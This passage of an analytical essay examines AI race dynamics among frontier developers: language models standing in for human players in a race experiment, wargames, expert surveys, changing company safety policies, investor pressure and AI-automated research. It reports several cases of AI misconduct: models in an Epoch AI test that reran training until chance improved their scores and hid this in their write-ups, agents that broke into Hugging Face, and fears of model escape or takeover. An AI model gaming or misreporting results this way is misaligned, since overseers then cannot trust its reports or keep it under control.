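Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants because models are cheap and don't drop out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) tried this with the same race, comparing 340 of the human players with seven models. Most were small or fast versions. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself.

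The table shows how often five of the AI models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round. The theoretical prediction comes from a model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players imitate the strategies that earn the most.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
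| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to an all-or-nothing policy, playing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 was cautious overall, choosing Unsafe 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds. People's choices were far from the theoretical prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han could make their model resemble the human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour.

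GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good substitute for people only if one compares averages. In the first five rounds, it played Unsafe 54 percent of the time and people did so 56 percent of the time, but the model and people chose their moves differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last choice accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

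People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same AI model did. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano kept to three of them 95 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. A simulation that uses copies of one AI model for every company would therefore leave out unusual companies. This matters because in many of the race models above, a single reckless developer is enough to make all the others hurry.

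A model's instructions could affect its play more than the game did. Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The boldest description raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk made almost no difference.

They also ran races of three, four and five companies, but only with the two OpenAI models.

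| | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. This is weak evidence against the theoretical models in which more competitors lead to less care, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. There were also only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk level and group size.

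It is unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and updated that state correctly after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on labels. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, changing the story told about the race affected its play when P meant Safe but not when Q did. They did not run these tests on the seven newer models, which may well do better.

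A prediction of a company's behavior from one of these models would reflect the model and its instructions as much as the incentives of a race. Models are more useful for checking an experiment before people take part, for example to see whether a change of wording alters the results.

### Games with experts

Simulation games let players, who often know the field, make almost any move, while an online experiment reduces a company's decision to two buttons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, and a typical session lasted four to five hours.

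Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team divided its research effort among branches of AI and could take two actions it made up itself, such as passing a law, proposing a treaty or hacking a rival. Teams chose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and could keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength. If a team built the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually determined whether it was safe.

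In the games, companies almost always raced when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Spying and deception were common. One company signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

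Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and each then rolled separately for safety. This makes such an ending more dangerous than one with a single winner. If each AI had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two teams and 51 percent with three.

Cooperation usually came from governments, through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Agreements that players rushed to draft near the end of the game often collapsed within minutes. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the outcome usually depended on a final dice roll, because the facilitators doubted that anyone could be sure the AI was safe.

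Such games are good at revealing events that most of the mathematical models above leave out, such as a military strike, a change of president or the nationalisation of a company. The games are much less good at showing how likely these events are. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so frequent racing in it is weak evidence about whether real companies would race.

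The 43 sessions are far from 43 independent observations. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves, compared notes between sessions and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest.

The players were also not a random sample. Most belonged to groups that had asked to play, and the rest played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 sessions included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. Such players probably make more realistic moves than the public would, but many also arrive expecting a race and may act out what they have read. Only four sessions were for AI companies. Employees of these companies may know exactly how their company makes decisions, but they face no real consequences for ruining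 an imaginary one.

### What experts say about competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

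One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Only the 68 experts who claimed expertise in that subject rated it. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

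They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for competition and for three other risks that the experts rated among the most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
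|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 under business as usual, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, but these experts seem to have thought it easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that a higher risk has more room to fall. That could explain some of the differences between risks, but it does not easily explain this one, because competition started lower than the other three and still fell by more than half, while they fell by around two fifths. The uncertainty is large, though, as the 95 percent interval for competition under business as usual runs from 12.0 to 21.6 percent.

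Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second scenario vague, so it is also unclear what the experts imagined would reduce the risk. One participant suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company, use it to police each other and set minimum safety standards, but was less sure what would work between countries. Another expected companies to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was likely, as carmakers and chemical companies had done with their products.

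The 16.6 percent covers heavy financial losses as well as deaths, so it is not a forecast of human extinction, or even of a million deaths. Another participant noted that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost a year's work, the harm would qualify as catastrophic. The categories also overlap, so adding the rows would count some disasters more than once. For example, a company that rushed out an AI able to design weapons could appear in three rows of the table.

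The experts were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting. In earlier forecasting research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a strong forecasting record did. Those who volunteer for a study of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, so most were judging from outside how such companies respond to competition. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to which dangers specialists take seriously, but they don't measure how much less careful a particular company becomes when a rival gets close.

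### What researchers think about slowing down

Saeri and colleagues asked about dangers and who should deal with them, but not whether AI development should slow down. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closer to that question in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 AI researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees disagreed about regulatory red lines (limits that developers would not be allowed to cross). Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Some were particularly worried about AI accelerating its own progress in secret, and some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

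University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. People inside the companies may know more, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies. The 25 interviews by Field and colleagues can show the range of reasons that researchers give, but they are too few to estimate what proportion of the profession would support a slowdown.

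A larger survey would have to specify whether developers would slow down together or alone, because the answers may differ. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They would count as supporters if asked only whether AI should slow down, but might count as opponents if asked whether their own companies should slow down first.

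The statement on pacing that AI company employees signed in July 2026 avoids this problem by calling for the means to slow down together. But the signatures do not show how many of the signers' colleagues disagreed.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and which ways to address each look most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries. Finding that agreement could make restraint easier by giving each side some reassurance about the other.

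## Observation: what developers have done under competition

The players in the race experiment had £2 at stake and no earlier promises to keep. Frontier developers, by contrast, have published safety policies that describe what they will do if their models become dangerous, and have revised those policies as the race has gone on. Comparing the versions shows when companies began to make their promises depend on what their rivals do. Policies alone cannot show how careful a company is, so its tests, releases and contracts are evidence too.

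### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. It promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its precautions fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. It could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

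Commenters in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether developers that made such promises ever meant to pause alone. The 2023 footnote suggests that Anthropic did. So does *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, which said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps its most notable part. However, the board could amend the policy, so Anthropic never promised to keep its terms unchanged.

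Anthropic has amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, often for reasons that had little to do with rivals. The changelog in the policy (2026) records that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because three months left too little time for thorough work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first applied the third level's safeguards to a model, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason for this change, although the timing looks convenient. It thought the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which an insider who stole the model was unlikely to cause.

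Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, says in a footnote that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 footnote, and it came nine months before the widely reported revision.

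That revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. If one developer paused while others carried on, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

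Three commitments now depend on competitors. They appear in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
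| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

The table does not cover a careless competitor that is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases outside the table. In many of the models above, this kind of race is the most dangerous. In terms of the payoff tables, Anthropic used to promise to take care whatever its rivals did, and now promises to take care if it is well ahead or has strong evidence that they are taking care too. That is a sensible way to play a stag hunt, but a single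 careless or secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment that depends on such evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable, arguing that honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not have kept. Even if GovAI is right, the episode makes cooperation harder, because rivals now know that a developer may withdraw its most important promise before facing a serious test of it.

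### When a rival releases first

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It said in the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and requires safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower.

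*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions that OpenAI set for adjusting its requirements. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the framework more generally, arguing that it isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

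Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, promising to test its models for abilities that could cause severe harm and to plan protective measures for any model that came close to having them. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some measures protect society only if everyone takes them. For example, guarding a model against thieves achieves little if they can steal an equally capable one from a rival. By the middle of 2025, all three companies had reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less.

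Their reasoning is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives terrorists a 10 percent chance of making a biological weapon. Terrorists who already have that model gain little from another, so a second unguarded release might raise the chance to 11 percent. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds a separate risk. If two models each have a 10 percent chance of escaping, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one escapes, so the second company has nearly doubled the danger.

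OpenAI's third condition should rule out an adjustment in the second case, if the company applies it honestly. Anthropic included no such check in its 2025 footnote and assumed that the added risk would be small. Even for weapons, the reasoning lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, since each of the others can cite that developer's release as justification.

### Testing time and release dates

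OpenAI also said in its April 2025 announcement that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which did not need a major new training run. It said experts would still carry out deeper checks. Automated tests are not necessarily worse than human testing, and they can cover more cases. But OpenAI was fitting its tests to its release schedule, while a more cautious company might let testing determine when it releases models.

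That same month, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess its newest models, while testers of GPT-4 had months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish the document describing its safety tests until about three weeks later.

The best evidence that development has outpaced testing comes from Anthropic. Explaining its 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. The company therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Testing can fall behind in this way even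 if no one cuts a test short, because models become out of date sooner while laboratory trials take as long as before.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had not yet decided how to respond to a model that reached Critical, its highest danger threshold. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold for hacking. The company had also just dealt with a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework at the time. A company has the strongest incentive to write rules that are easy to meet when it has a valuable model awaiting release.

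OpenAI also added monitoring that increased the computing power it needed by about 20 percent, Constantin reported, which is a serious handicap if rivals do without such monitoring. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical threshold and said it needed stronger safeguards before release. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed such dangers, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

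### One company refuses and another agrees

In the days after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it refused to let an important customer, the US Defense Department, use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the department's classified networks.

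OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics replied that OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Without the full terms that each company offered or rejected, it is hard to tell how much their positions differed. The case also does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards because of competition, since it might have signed the same agreement if Anthropic had never been involved.

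The case shows that one company's refusal can have little effect on a customer when a rival sells something similar. Anthropic could deny the Pentagon only its own product, whereas ASML is the only seller of its type of chip-making machine.

Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced what other companies were willing to sign, or what the public expected of them. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the following days, so some consumers seem to have rewarded the company. But a surge in downloads measures support only briefly, while the supply-chain label lasted much longer, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September.

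### Investors and the cost of waiting

Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Since then it has taken on far more investors who expect it to grow. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each in an offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The previous record was $75 billion, raised by SpaceX in June. Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so about $79 billion went to Anthropic.

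That much cash could pay for a long pause, but investors bought the shares because they expected growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its products could serve a market worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf believes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere about the dangers of AI, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Other developers face similar pressures. Anthropic was the first major AI lab to go public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but OpenAI plans to follow.

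Investors do not always punish caution. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the offering, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. They had fallen below the offer price a week earlier, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. AI shares fell after September's calls for a slower pace, and one morning's trading cannot show which reaction is more typical. Investors might also react differently to a delay of six months.

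### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also make developers more careful. He says a company can show that a responsible practice is affordable, then use competition for staff, customers and publicity to make its rivals adopt it. He calls this a "race to the top", and does not use the term to mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

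Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Good researchers are scarce, so a developer that loses several of them over a safety practice has a selfish reason to copy it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom, but considers this kind of pressure a powerful way to counteract it.

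Several of Anthropic's practices spread to other developers. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. GovAI counts eleven other companies that followed Anthropic, and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies. Some developers have also copied Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. After Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, OpenAI did something similar, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

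Developers have also held back work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 and set stronger conditions for releasing Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic has also finished some safety work early despite competition. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to match or exceed everything that hundreds of outside participants could find. Anthropic set the goal and the deadline itself, but it had described success as uncertain.

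This evidence counts against the view that competition only erodes safety. However, the practices that spread most easily have been published frameworks and filters, which demand far less of a company than stopping. The most demanding commitment in Anthropic's first policy was to pause regardless of what rivals did, and Anthropic has since abandoned it. A race to the top also depends on people being able to see what a company does. Job candidates can read a safety framework, but they cannot easily tell whether a team needed another month to test a model. Much of the evidence about hiring is Amodei's own account, which he has an obvious interest in believing.

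Amodei's argument also gives a careful company a reason to race. He acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but also that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Judging the strategy requires knowing whether Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety more than it has accelerated their work, and nobody has measured either.

### Is competition the cause?

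Anthropic gave several reasons for its 2026 revision besides its rivals. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that some safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for any single company. Anthropic would have faced the problems with tests and security even without competitors.

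The political climate is harder to separate from competition, because governments that want to win a race are reluctant to slow their own companies. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that the race was their own fault. If he is right, developers helped create the conditions they now give as reasons for promising less.

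A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence of its motives. It can blame rivals for a change it wanted anyway, or, if it took less care because of competition, it might prefer to say that it had learned more about the risks.

No industry builds the same technology without competition, so researchers have nothing to compare these developers with. Comparing one company at different times does not isolate the effect of competition either, because several things have changed since 2023. Rivalry has intensified, models have become more capable, tests have become harder to interpret and governments have changed their priorities. Any of these could explain a revised policy.

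In November, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and proposed that the law impose waiting periods on all of them. Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a wait of 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. One would expect such a gap if competition makes a company less careful than it would like everyone to be. The comparison is rough, however, because Amodei also said Anthropic might lengthen its wait, and a law would probably take effect later, when models are more capable and a longer wait may be easier to justify.

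## Observation: which AI capabilities arrived first

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that can help build their successors, an ability many safety researchers hoped would come late. At various times, they wanted brain emulation, narrow tools or reliable alignment to come first. Instead, developers automated programming early and are now automating AI research, which speeds up the race.

### What safety researchers wanted first

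Brain emulation, which Bostrom once thought might be a safer route to superintelligence, is still far off. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. Shiu and colleagues used the fly's diagram to build a simplified simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. The simulation is far from being a copy of an individual fly, because the diagram does not directly show how strong each connection is or how experience changes it. Brain research also did not lead to the neuromorphic AI that worried Bostrom, and language models learned from text instead.

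Narrow tools came before agents, but only briefly. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each doing a limited task, without a general agent. Early chatbots were a little like this, since they answered questions and left people to act. But the writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that customers would prefer an AI that does a job to one that only gives advice, and so far Branwen has been right. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later it could complete 12-hour tasks, and agents now delegate hours of work to other agents.

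The third hope was to have reliable alignment before AI could do AI research, but the ability to do AI research is arriving first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its next generation. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

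Amodei doubts that slowing down earlier would have helped alignment much. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has an interest in this view because he spent those years building more capable models, but if he is right, some alignment research could not have been done until models became more capable.

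Some safety researchers wanted to automate alignment research early. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, which would then work out how to align stronger systems. The company disbanded the team within a year, but others have pursued the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

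### Why programming came early

Programmers are expensive and do almost all their work on computers, so companies will pay a lot for AI that can do some of it. A computer can also check much of that work. In SWE-bench, a standard test, a model gets a real codebase and a bug report, and its fix counts only if it passes the project's own tests. Developers can use similar checks in training, letting a model make millions of attempts and rewarding the successful ones without paying anyone to grade them. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years.

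AI also became very good at mathematics early. Computers can check proofs, but few customers pay for theorems, which suggests that automatic checking matters even where there is little money to be made. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that they published about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

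The need for automatic checks also helps explain why alignment lags behind. Nobody has an automatic test of whether a model has the goals its developers intended, and training on an imperfect test can reward a model for passing it without having those goals.

Programming also attracts developers because it speeds up their own work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Even a smaller gain would produce increasing returns like those in Arthur's model, because each better programming model helps its owner build the next. A developer that had concentrated on safer but less useful abilities would probably have fallen behind in everything else too.

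### How much AI research AI can do

Claude is now very good at improving code when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

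Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already improved. In a METR experiment based on a public contest to speed up AI training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise (The Decoder). METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that frontier developers use.

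Claude is less good at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

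AI's weak judgement limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to programming and the other half to deciding what to do. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55 percent as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double the speed.

The best outside estimate of the overall effect happens to be close to that. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. According to METR's *Independent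 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Competition therefore makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast developers are progressing.

In November, Pachocki (2026) published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well OpenAI's models predict text after initial training alone, although he knew the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability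 given to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

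There are several reasons to doubt that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that unlikely, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so the measure misses the large improvements from later stages of training. Broader indices of capability do not show the same sudden change. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The figures also do not show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from people or extra chips.

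In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. It gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group compared the results with those of a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

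Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Someone therefore has to check everything such a model reports, which uses up much of the time the model saves. Developers have a commercial reason to fix this kind of dishonesty, since doing so improves both safety and speed.

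Two newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, still could not match it. This suggests that they struggle to carry out ideas, not just to come up with them. The test covered only one discovery, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

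The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch", according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). He argued that faster programming under human supervision is very different from AI improving itself. The distinction matters for predicting when people might lose control of AI, but it matters less for race pressure. If AI doubles one developer's pace, its rivals have to respond even if people still choose the experiments.

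### Giving defenders a head start

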